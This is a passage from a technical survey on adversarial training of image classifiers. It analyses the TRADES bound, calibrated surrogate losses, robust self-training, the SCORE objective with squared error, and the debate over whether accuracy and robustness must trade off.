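To show that lowering one of the two errors can raise the other, Zhang and colleagues spread inputs evenly over the line from 0 to 1 and cut it into stripes of width $\epsilon$. The correct label alternates between stripes, starting with −1 and then 1. The Bayes optimal classifier, which predicts the most likely label at every point, makes no natural errors. But every point lies within $\epsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can flip every prediction. A classifier that always predicts 1 is wrong half the time, but no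 attack can change its predictions.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Natural error plus β times boundary error equals β for the Bayes optimal classifier and 1/2 for the constant classifier, so the classifier with the lower sum switches from the first to the second as β rises past 1/2. TRADES similarly tends to the Bayes optimal classifier as β approaches zero and to the constant classifier as β grows without limit.

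In this example a permitted perturbation changes the correct answer along with the prediction. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, object that image perturbations are supposed to be imperceptible. A human is then both accurate and robust, so a classifier without the conflict exists. (Pang and colleagues instead trace the conflict to the definition of robust error.)

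Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the trade-off to limited training data and illustrate this with linear regression on three features. Suppose the true weights on the first two features are 1 and 0. A single training point, (0, 0, 1), determines only the third weight. Training picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so the first two come out as 0 and 0. Adding the correctly labelled point (1, 1, 0) forces them to sum to 1, and the smallest choice is now 1/2 and 1/2. If the mean square of the first feature is 1 and that of the second is 7, the added point raises the expected squared error on ordinary inputs from 1 to 2.

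On CIFAR-10, they found that the gap in clean accuracy between standard training and PGD training shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that much of the trade-off seen in practice might disappear with enough data. The split into natural and boundary error would still hold, but reducing one would no longer have to raise the other.

### Calibrated surrogate losses

Gradient descent cannot minimise an error count, because each example's error is either 0 or 1, which gives no useful gradient. Trainers therefore minimise a surrogate loss $\phi(f(x)y)$, such as the hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \max\{1-\alpha, 0\}$, or the logistic loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \log_2(1+e^{-\alpha})$, which is the two-class cross-entropy measured in bits.

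A surrogate is useful only if a low surrogate loss implies few errors. Consider one input whose label is 1 with probability $\eta$. Giving it the score $\alpha$ costs, on average,

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

The loss is classification-calibrated if, for every $\eta$ other than 1/2, scores that are zero or have the wrong sign give a strictly higher expected loss than the best score. With the hinge loss and $\eta = 0.8$, the best score is 1 and its expected loss is 0.4, while the lowest expected loss for a score of zero or below is 1, a gap of 0.6.

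The function $\psi$ records this gap. For a label probability of $(1+\theta)/2$, $\psi(\theta)$ is the gap itself or, where the gap is not a convex function of $\theta$, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For the hinge loss $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. Zhang and colleagues take from Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe the inequality

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big)$$

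where $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss and the stars mark the lowest values that any classifier can reach. If the hinge loss is 0.02 above its minimum, the natural error is at most 0.02 above its own. For the logistic loss the guarantee is only about 0.17, because $\psi^{-1}$ behaves like a square root near zero.

### The upper bound

Zhang and colleagues proved that for every two-class classifier $f$, every distribution of data and every $\lambda > 0$,

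$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} \le \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)$$

The left side is how much the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. On the right, $\mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)$ is the set of inputs within $\epsilon$ of $X$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The product $f(X')f(X)$ is positive when the clean and attacked predictions agree and negative when they differ. The loss $\phi$ must be calibrated and nonnegative, with $\phi(0) \ge 1$.

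The proof has three steps:

1. The decomposition turns the left side into the excess natural error plus the boundary error.
2. Calibration bounds the excess natural error by the first term on the right.
3. The boundary error is at most the share of *all* inputs within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, including those the classifier gets wrong. For each of these inputs some permitted $X'$ makes the product zero or negative, and a decreasing loss $\phi$ is then at least 1. For the remaining inputs $\phi$ is at least 0. The average worst-case $\phi$ is therefore at least as large as this share.

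The third step removes the label, which is why the TRADES penalty compares two predictions with each other. As a result, the bound counts wrong predictions near the boundary twice, because the natural error already includes them.

Dividing by a positive $\lambda$ never changes a sign, so the bound holds for any positive $\lambda$, but its size depends on $\lambda$. Suppose a network classifies every clean input correctly with a margin of 2, and an attacker can lower the margin to 1 on 70% of inputs and to −1 on the other 30%. The boundary error is then 0.30. With the hinge loss, the second term of the bound is 0.90 at $\lambda = 1$, 0.60 at $\lambda = 2$ and 0.80 at $\lambda = 4$. Its minimum over $\lambda$ is 0.60, twice the boundary error.

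### How tight the bound is

A second theorem gives a matching lower bound. It requires at least two possible inputs and a loss that tends to zero for large positive arguments. For any excess error $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and any small $\xi > 0$, there are a distribution, a classifier and a $\lambda$ such that $\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\mathrm{nat}} = \theta$ and

$$\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi \le \psi\Big(\theta - \mathbb{E}\max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X')f(X)/\lambda\big)\Big) + \xi$$

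Rearranging the upper bound shows that the left side can't be smaller than the same expression without $\xi$. The two bounds are therefore nearly equal, and Zhang and colleagues call their upper bound the tightest possible that holds for all distributions and classifiers.

However, the case they construct is unusual. It has two possible inputs, for both of which the best answer is 1, and a classifier that answers −1 everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, so it has no boundary error, and all its excess error is natural error. A small enough $\lambda$ shrinks the penalty almost to zero. The construction therefore shows that the older calibration inequality is tight, but it doesn't show how closely the penalty follows the boundary error when that error isn't zero.

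Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the two sides of the upper bound for a small network trained to distinguish handwritten ones from threes, with the hinge loss and $\epsilon = 0.1$. For $\lambda$ between 2 and 5, the gap was at most 0.0068, which they describe as very small. But the robust error was only 0.0057 to 0.0066 and the lowest natural error was zero, so the right side was about twice the left in every run.

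### From the bound to the KL penalty

To get a training loss, Zhang and colleagues drop the constants and the function $\psi^{-1}$ and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\{\phi\big(f(X)Y\big) + \max_{X' \in \mathbb{B}(X,\epsilon)} \phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big\}$$

TRADES omits $\psi^{-1}$ from its training loss and uses $\lambda$ to make up for it approximately. For the logistic loss, this omission is a large change. When the natural loss is 0.02 above its minimum, $\psi^{-1}$ has a slope of about 4, so a small decrease in the natural loss improves the bound about four times as much as an equal decrease in the penalty. With $\lambda$ held fixed, that corresponds to multiplying the penalty by about 0.24. The slope also changes as the natural loss falls, so the bound does not determine a single value of β or predict which value will give the best test accuracy.

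The usual TRADES loss extends the two-class version to more classes, a step that Zhang and colleagues call a heuristic. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues noted in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the published formula uses the model's prediction on the attacked input as the label, while the released code uses its prediction on the natural input.

The third step of the proof fails when the penalty is the KL divergence. Suppose an attack moves a prediction from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The predicted class changes, so this input adds 1 to the count that the penalty should bound, but its KL divergence is only 0.0008. β would have to exceed 1,000 for β times the divergence to reach 1. The cross-entropy between the two predictions is large enough, at just over 1 bit, because it includes the entropy of the natural prediction. TRADES with a KL penalty and an ordinary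 β is therefore not an upper bound on robust error.

The decomposition alone does not support a large β either. Robust error counts a wrong prediction and a correct but fragile one equally, which corresponds to β = 1. If β = 6 were applied to the exact errors, a correct but fragile prediction would count six times as much as a wrong one. The choice of β = 6 has to be justified by the small size of the KL divergence on real predictions, or by experiments.

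### Whether the bound favours TRADES over PGD training

The adversarial loss is also an upper bound on robust error, since a decreasing $\phi$ with $\phi(0) \ge 1$ is at least 1 whenever an attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the bound might be loose in complex problems and might not capture the trade-off. In the hinge example above, the adversarial loss averages 0.60, the same value TRADES achieves with its best $\lambda$.

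Even a tighter upper bound on robust error does not always lead to a better classifier. Suppose classifiers A and B have robust errors of 0.30 and 0.40. A loose bound is 0.90 for A and 1.00 for B, while a tighter one is 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B. Minimising the loose bound selects A, but minimising the tighter one selects B, which has the higher robust error.

The decomposition also does not favour comparing two predictions over using the label. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the difference penalty equals the boundary error. The corresponding TRADES penalty is larger because it includes wrong predictions near the boundary. *Robust Alignment* (2026) criticises TRADES for applying the penalty whether or not the natural prediction is correct. It describes a follow-up method, MART, that uses the robust error for every image and adds the boundary term only for misclassified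 ones. Yang, Kong and Kim, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, also vary the penalty, making it stronger for the images most vulnerable to attack.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) adds a nonlocal total variation to the natural loss, which roughly measures how much of the decision boundary lies near the data. The paper describes this objective as very similar to TRADES and notes that both coincide with adversarial training when the loss is the absolute error. For TRADES, this holds only if the worst perturbation moves the prediction away from the label, because the TRADES penalty doesn't use labels and so also counts movement towards the label.

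### Calibration against an attacker

The calibration in the TRADES proof concerns natural error only. The bound also compares robust error with the lowest possible *natural* error, which may be unachievable under attack. In the striped example the lowest robust error is 1/2, so the right side of the bound is at least 1/2 for every classifier. A stronger property is consistency, which means that as the training loss approaches its minimum, so does the robust error. $\mathcal{H}$-consistency is the same property restricted to a given set $\mathcal{H}$ of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture.

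Losses calibrated for natural error can fail against an attacker. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argues against using any convex loss, including the hinge and logistic losses, for robust linear classifiers. When the two labels are about equally likely, convex losses favour scores near zero, where a small perturbation can flip the prediction. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) concludes that many commonly used surrogate losses have no guarantee.

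Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the TRADES loss is not $\mathcal{H}$-consistent in general. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise describes TRADES as non-calibrated, because it approximates a divergence term. It proposes giving the attacker and the trainer separate objectives instead of having both optimise one surrogate. These results rule out a general guarantee for TRADES, but they don't imply that it performs badly on any particular dataset.

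*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proposes a replacement with the same two-part structure,

$$\ell(h/\rho, x, y) + \nu \max_{x'} \|\Delta(x') - \Delta(x)\|_2$$

where $h$ is the vector of logits, $\Delta$ lists how far the true class's logit exceeds each of the others, and $\rho$ and $\nu$ are constants. Its guarantee measures the distance to the lowest *robust* error in $\mathcal{H}$, which is the right target. But the bound subtracts the minimum of a different, smaller loss, so it may stay above zero even when training succeeds perfectly.

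In tests that copied an existing TRADES set-up, the new loss raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 0.7 points and slightly raised clean accuracy. The loss with the better guarantee therefore also performed better, but the experiment cannot show that the guarantee caused the improvement. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) also reports that losses of this family outperform TRADES.

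### A penalty that needs no labels

The TRADES penalty has the practical advantage of working on unlabelled images. Its attacker does not use the label, and *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (2025) considers it sensible to assume that an attacker does not know the future outcome. If the attacker does know it, the average absolute error exceeds the paper's measure of risk by at most the average size of the noise.

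Carmon and colleagues used unlabelled images in robust self-training. They first trained an ordinary network on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. This network then assigned pseudo-labels to 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 came. They then trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss, which uses the pseudo-labels only in its natural loss term.

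The theoretical argument uses two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is large. About $n_0$ labelled points are enough for reasonable natural accuracy. With a simple classifier, a robust error below 0.1% takes about $4n_0\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ labelled points. Self-training reaches the same robust error with $n_0$ labelled points and about $288n_0\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ unlabelled ones. Robustness therefore takes many more examples than natural accuracy in this model, but the extra examples don't need labels.

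Raghunathan and colleagues tested which part of robust self-training helps. The table gives their results and those of Carmon and colleagues, in percent, under PGD attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | none | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| TRADES | none | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Label-free penalty alone on the unlabelled images | 500,000 | 83.2 | 56.5 |
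| Robust self-training with PGD training | 500,000 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7 | 63.1 |

Using only the label-free penalty on the new images added about one point of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. The large gain also required pseudo-labels, which PGD training can use too. PGD training gained 12.7 points from the extra images and TRADES gained 7.7, although the PGD baseline matches the published figures of an older network and may reflect a weaker training recipe.

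The pseudo-labels do not have to be perfect. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra training images. Robust accuracy at 4/255 was 75.3% without these images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, training on 8,000 labelled images plus the unlabelled ones gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

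The regression example shows how self-training can also protect natural accuracy. The weights 1/2 and 1/2 fit the extra point but give an error of 2. Many other pairs also fit it, and self-training selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard predictor's. That pair is 7/8 and 1/8, and its error is 1/8, compared with 1 for the standard predictor. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise, robust self-training never has a higher natural error than the standard predictor, and that its robust error equals its natural error. The proof assumes unlimited unlabelled data and perturbations that never change the correct answer.

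## The theoretical case for squared error

PGD training and TRADES both encourage a network to keep its prediction the same when its input changes slightly. Pang and colleagues argue that both methods enforce too much of this smoothness, and that the excess is one of the main causes of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They define a different objective, which a trainer cannot compute on real images, and propose squared error as a practical way to approximate it.

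### Local invariance and local equivariance

Some images are ambiguous. A blurred photograph might show a cat with probability 0.9 and a dog with probability 0.1. Let $t$ be this true label distribution at the natural input $x$, and $t'$ the true distribution at the attacked input $x'$. The network's predictions at the two inputs are $p$ and $q$, as before. In this notation, PGD training minimises

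$$R_{\mathrm{PGD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,q)$$

This objective compares the prediction at every nearby point with the label distribution at the centre, so it favours the same prediction throughout the neighbourhood. Pang and colleagues call this local invariance. If the true distribution varies from point to point, overlapping neighbourhoods give conflicting targets for the same point, and the true distribution no longer minimises the objective.

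Suppose the data contain only two inputs, A and B, which are equally common, and an attacker can perturb either into the other. The true probability of "cat" is 0.9 at A and 0.6 at B. Predicting 0.75 at both inputs minimizes the PGD objective, so a network that predicts the true probabilities does worse under it.

| Predicted probability of "cat" | KL at natural inputs | PGD objective | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
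| 0.9 at A, 0.6 at B (true) | 0 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0.75 at both | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.072 |

The last column is the replacement that Pang and colleagues propose, the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE:

$$R_{\mathrm{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'}\,\mathrm{KL}(t'\,\|\,q)$$

The attacker still looks for the worst nearby point, but the objective compares the prediction there with the true distribution at that same point. Predictions may therefore change wherever the true distribution changes, which Pang and colleagues call local equivariance. A model that matches the true distribution always has a SCORE of zero. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) similarly distinguishes being correct at every nearby point from being consistent with a correctly classified centre.

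The attacker in the formula for the PGD objective sees only the label distribution, whereas a real attacker sees the sampled label before choosing a perturbation. Pang and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent for gradient-based training, but the objective values differ. For the true predictions in the example, the average cross-entropy is 0.96 if the attacker sees the label and 0.77 otherwise. For the constant prediction, it is 0.56 in both cases. Real PGD training therefore penalises varying predictions even more than the formula implies, which strengthens Pang and colleagues' argument.

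### The one-dimensional demonstration

Pang and colleagues illustrated the problem with a two-class example in which each input is a single number and perturbations are at most 1. They drew 60,000 labelled examples from a known distribution, enough to make sampling error small, and trained a small network with two hidden layers for 500 steps. The network converged to a curve visibly different from the true probabilities when trained with the PGD objective, but nearly matched them when trained with SCORE. Pang and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the network's limited capacity.

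They repeated the experiment with six examples and reported that SCORE extracted more information from them than the other objectives did. But SCORE training also used the true probabilities at the attacked points, so its six examples contained much more information than six ordinary labels. These probabilities are not available for photographs.

The demonstration is about probabilities, which a network can get wrong without misclassifying anything. In the example with A and B, "cat" is the more likely label at both points, and both networks in the table choose it. If the true probability of "cat" at B were 0.4 instead, the best constant answer would be 0.65, which gives the wrong label at B. But the perturbation would then also change the correct label, which Pang and colleagues assume does not happen in image classification.

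With two classes, the point holds more generally. If no permitted perturbation changes the correct answer, inputs with different correct answers have no permitted neighbours in common. Smoothing then only has to blend distributions that favour the same class, so the blend can favour that class too. The fall in clean accuracy therefore needs a cause beyond the mismatch between $t$ and $q$, such as limited data or a network that cannot represent the best solution.

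### Bounding SCORE with a true distance

To minimise SCORE directly, one needs the gradient of the true label distribution with respect to the image. Pang and colleagues tried to estimate this gradient with score matching, a technique for learning the gradient of a log-density, but the estimates varied too much to be useful, so they used bounds instead.

Replace the KL divergence in both objectives with a distance $D$ that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Theorem 1 then states that

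$$\left|R^D_{\mathrm{PGD}} - C^D\right| \le R^D_{\mathrm{SCORE}} \le R^D_{\mathrm{PGD}} + C^D, \qquad C^D = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'} D(t,t')$$

The constant $C^D$ measures how smooth the data is, or how far the true label distribution can move within the permitted perturbation. It is small if nearby images have nearly the same label distribution, and it does not depend on the network. Nobody can compute it for real photographs, but Pang and colleagues expect it to be larger for more complex datasets.

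The upper bound follows from

$$D(t',q) \le D(t',t) + D(t,q)$$

by taking the worst case of each term on the right and averaging over the data. The same inequality with the three distributions in other positions gives the lower bound.

Neither the KL divergence nor squared error satisfies the triangle inequality. The KL divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4) is 0.226, but the two steps through (0.75, 0.25) add up to only 0.122. For squared error, the direct value is 0.18 and the two steps add up to 0.09. Theorem 1 therefore covers the Euclidean distance but not its square.

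Theorem 2 brings squared error back in. If $\phi$ is an increasing convex function, then

$$\left|R^D_{\mathrm{SCORE}} - C^D\right| \le \phi^{-1}\!\left(R^{\phi\circ D}_{\mathrm{PGD}}\right)$$

where $\phi\circ D$ means applying $\phi$ to the distance. An increasing function does not change which perturbation is worst, and convexity ensures that $\phi$ of the average distance is at most the average of $\phi$. With the Euclidean distance and $\phi(d) = d^2$, SCORE is at most the constant plus the square root of the squared-error PGD objective. Pang and colleagues needed such a function because plain distances trained poorly in their experiments.

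### What the bounds say about squared error

Squared error still pushes the model towards local invariance, because its PGD objective compares the attacked prediction with the label distribution at the centre. In the example with A and B, the best prediction under squared error is 0.75 at both points, as with KL.

The upper bound on SCORE is also lower for this constant prediction than for the true probabilities. With Euclidean distance, the constant in the bound is 0.424. The bound is 0.849 for the true probabilities, whose SCORE is zero, and 0.636 for the constant prediction, whose SCORE is 0.212. Minimising the bound therefore leads away from the distribution that SCORE was meant to recover.

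Nor do the bounds rule out KL. Pinsker's inequality states that the KL divergence is at least half the square of the $\ell_1$ distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. From it, Pang and colleagues derive

$$\left|R^{\ell_1}_{\mathrm{SCORE}} - C^{\ell_1}\right| \le \sqrt{2R_{\mathrm{PGD}}}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{PGD}}$ is the original KL objective. Ordinary PGD training thus minimises an upper bound on a version of SCORE too.

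Squared error gives a tighter bound in one sense. If one probability vector exceeds another by a total of $s$ in some entries, it falls short by the same total in the others, so the squared distance between them is at most $2s^2$. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least $2s^2$. Squared error is therefore never larger than KL, so its bound on the Euclidean version of SCORE is at least as tight. But a tighter bound does not necessarily select a better network, as the comparison of TRADES with PGD training showed.

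Theorem 2 also holds for many other losses, including the squared $\ell_1$ distance, the fourth power of any distance, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL whose square root is a distance. Pang and colleagues present squared error as one example. The theorem does not rank the losses it covers, so their choice rests on an experiment comparing several losses under a PGD attack.

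### PGD training and TRADES under a true distance

Theorem 3 connects the two training methods. For a true distance $D$ and $\beta \ge 1$,

$$R^D_{\mathrm{PGD}} \le R^D_{\mathrm{TRADES}} \le (1+2\beta)\,R^D_{\mathrm{PGD}}$$

where the TRADES objective is the average of $D(t,p) + \beta\max_{x'} D(p,q)$. The proof uses the triangle inequality twice:

1. For the lower bound, $D(t,q) \le D(t,p) + D(p,q)$. Multiplying the last term by a β of at least 1 cannot make the right side smaller.
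2. For the upper bound, $D(p,q) \le D(t,p) + D(t,q)$. The TRADES objective for one input is therefore at most $(1+\beta)D(t,p) + \beta\max_{x'}D(t,q)$. The natural input is one of the attacker's options, so $D(t,p)$ is at most $\max_{x'}D(t,q)$, and the total is at most $1+2\beta$ times that maximum.

Pang and colleagues call the two objectives equivalent in the same sense as two equivalent norms: if one approaches zero, so does the other. This matters when a large network is trained on fixed labels, because its training loss may get close to zero. It matters less when the true labels are uncertain, because the lowest possible value of the PGD objective may then be well above zero.

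The theorem allows the two methods to rank networks differently. At β = 6 the factor is 13, so if two networks have PGD objectives of 0.1 and 0.3, their TRADES objectives may lie anywhere from 0.1 to 1.3 and from 0.3 to 3.9, respectively. The second network could therefore have the lower TRADES objective. The theorem guarantees the same ranking only if one PGD objective is more than 13 times the other. Pang and colleagues infer from the theorem that a smaller β makes TRADES more like PGD training, but even at β = 1 the factor is 3.

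The theorem also does not cover the squared-error loss that Pang and colleagues trained with. In the earlier three-class example, the squared-error TRADES loss at β = 1 is 0.32, below the squared-error PGD loss of 0.62, which would be its lower bound if the theorem held for squared error.

A weaker version does hold. The square of a sum, $(a+b)^2$, is at most $2a^2+2b^2$, and putting this into the same proof gives

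$$\tfrac{1}{2}R^{\mathrm{SE}}_{\mathrm{PGD}} \le R^{\mathrm{SE}}_{\mathrm{TRADES}} \le (1+4\beta)\,R^{\mathrm{SE}}_{\mathrm{PGD}}$$

where SE stands for squared error. At β = 6, the TRADES objective can be anywhere from half the PGD objective to 25 times it.

### Robust overfitting as over-smoothing

Theorem 1 also suggests an explanation for robust overfitting. Once training pushes the PGD objective below $C^D$, SCORE must be at least the difference between them, so any further decrease in the objective raises this lower bound. The network has become smoother than the data, and Pang and colleagues conclude that training should stop before this happens.

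Their one-dimensional example behaves this way. With Euclidean distance, the constant is about 0.12. The PGD objective and SCORE both fall for roughly the first 100 steps, until the PGD objective reaches the constant. SCORE then starts to rise while the PGD objective keeps falling. With KL, SCORE also starts to rise when the PGD objective is near the KL version of the constant.

Rice and colleagues observed robust overfitting in robust test accuracy, not in SCORE. Over-smoothing can raise SCORE even with unlimited data and without changing robust accuracy, as in the example with A and B. The constant is unknown for CIFAR-10, so nobody can check whether overfitting there begins at the predicted point. Pang and colleagues do not claim their explanation is conclusive.

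In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) start from the same mismatch but argue that the problem comes from the network fitting wrong labels. An attack may lower the true probability of "cat" from 1 to 0.9, but training still uses the label "cat". Across many similar images, this has the same effect as mislabelling 10% of them.

To test this, they attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once and then trained a network on the altered images in the ordinary way. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. Random noise of up to 80/255, which should not shift the labels in any particular direction, caused no overfitting. In very long PGD training, the robust test error of a fairly large network fell again after about 1,000 epochs. Networks trained on noisy labels are known to recover this way, but over-smoothing alone does not obviously explain the recovery.

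Their remedy relabels each attacked image with a mix of its original label and a previously trained robust network's prediction on that attacked image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the drop in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and last checkpoints from 5.93 points to 0.25 and raised the best accuracy from 47.35% to 49.05%. The new label estimates $t'$, the quantity that SCORE calls for, but the method keeps cross-entropy, so a trainer can act on the criticism of local invariance without adopting squared error.

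### Is the trade-off inherent?

Pang and colleagues claim that accuracy and robustness are compatible on average over the true data distribution. They concede that a trade-off can remain when training data are limited, but expect it to shrink as the data grow. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) had already called the trade-off an illusion that arises because the usual definition counts a perturbation as adversarial even when it changes the true label.

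The opposing case relies on distributions where clean accuracy and robustness provably conflict. In an example by Tsipras and colleagues, one feature usually matches the label, and many others are only weakly related to it. Averaging the weak features gives high clean accuracy, but a small shift in each reverses the average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that every robust classifier must ignore the weak features and accept lower clean accuracy.

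Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that image datasets do not look like this. They measured the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between training images of different classes. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.212, about seven times the usual perturbation of 0.031. They also found enough separation in three other datasets, after setting aside a few duplicated or very noisy images.

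Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. If classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can measure the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and choose the closest class. After a perturbation of size $r$, the input is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other. The scores based on these distances are locally Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic and comes from training methods that either fail to make networks smooth enough or generalise poorly.

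This explanation conflicts with that of Pang and colleagues, although both are optimistic. If the classes are fully separate, every image has one certain label and a perfect classifier can bring the original PGD objective as close to zero as desired, so the usual definition doesn't need to change. SCORE matters only if label distributions are uncertain and change within the permitted perturbation. The separation between images in a dataset can't show whether they do, because the dataset gives each image a single label, however ambiguous the image is.

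Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that poor generalisation is a large part of the problem. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 points more accurate under attack on training images than on test images. For TRADES at β = 6, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, raised robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%. For PGD training, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points.

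*Robust Alignment* reports evidence that full invariance around every image is unnecessary. In CIFAR-10 experiments, weakening the training attack on images close to the decision boundary hardly affected robustness, and a suitable attack strength improved clean accuracy. The paper concludes that a network's internal response should be allowed to change with the perturbation as long as the predicted label stays the same.

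In some settings, more data cannot remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training in its model loses a fixed amount of standard accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. Gaussian classes overlap, so the separation argument does not apply to them. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites Nakkiran, who instead attributes the loss of accuracy to classifiers that are too simple.

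A trainer may be unable to find an accurate and robust classifier even where one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of data distributions, each of which has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. An ordinary learning algorithm reaches 100% clean accuracy on all of them, but no algorithm averages even 51% robust accuracy from a finite sample. Yang and colleagues' existence proof relies on knowing every possible member of each class, and SCORE relies on knowing the true label probabilities, but a trainer with 50,000 labelled photographs knows neither.

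## How the losses behave during optimization

Zhang and colleagues derived the TRADES penalty from a bound on robust error, and Pang and colleagues proposed squared error to approximate SCORE. Both arguments concern the value of a loss and the classifier that minimises it, but each weight update in training follows the gradient of the loss on one batch. Two losses with similar minima can therefore lead the weights along very different paths.

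### Gradients on the attacked logits

Let $p$ and $q$ again be the natural and attacked predictions, and let $z'_k$ be the attacked logit of class $k$. With $p$ fixed, the only part of the KL divergence that depends on the attacked logits is $-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$. Since $\log q_i = z'_i - \log\sum_j e^{z'_j}$, this gives the derivative stated earlier:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z'_k} = q_k - p_k$$

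For squared error, the derivative of the softmax stays in the result:

$$\frac{\partial\,\|p-q\|_2^2}{\partial z'_k} = 2q_k\Big[(q_k-p_k) - \sum_i q_i(q_i-p_i)\Big]$$

If the attacked prediction is saturated, with nearly all the probability on one class, every entry of this gradient is close to zero. For the unlikely classes $q_k$ is tiny, and for the dominant class the two terms in the brackets almost cancel. The logarithm in KL contributes a factor of $1/q_i$ that removes this effect.

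The table compares the two gradients for the natural prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), first with the attacked prediction from the earlier example and then with a saturated one.

| Attacked prediction | KL | KL gradient | Squared distance | Squared-error gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.208 | (−0.300, 0.300, 0) | 0.18 | (−0.264, 0.270, −0.006) |
| (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) | 4.72 | (−0.699, 0.798, −0.099) | 1.14 | (−0.003, 0.005, −0.002) |

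In the first row, the gradients have similar lengths, 0.42 and 0.38. In the second, the KL gradient is about 180 times as long as the squared-error gradient. Squared error therefore does little to correct the attacked prediction on images where the attack succeeds completely, while KL makes its largest corrections there. Ignoring such images could help if the network cannot learn them, but it could also reduce robustness.

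The squared-error penalty still acts on the natural prediction of such an image. In the second row, its gradient on the natural logits is (0.50, −0.46, −0.05), more than 100 times as long as its gradient on the attacked logits. So this penalty mostly moves the natural prediction towards the attacked one, when it should do the reverse. For KL, the gradient on the natural logits is only 1.7 times as long. In a real network the same weights produce both sets of logits, so the effects are harder to separate.

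Squared error also slows the start of training. An untrained network gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$, and the gradient of the squared-error natural loss is then $2/K$ times that of cross-entropy. This ratio is one fifth on CIFAR-10 and one fiftieth on CIFAR-100, so a learning rate tuned for cross-entropy may be too low.

### The decoupled KL loss

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, proved that the KL divergence is equivalent, for gradient descent, to a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels. A soft label is a list of probabilities instead of a single correct class. In the notation used here, the decoupled loss is

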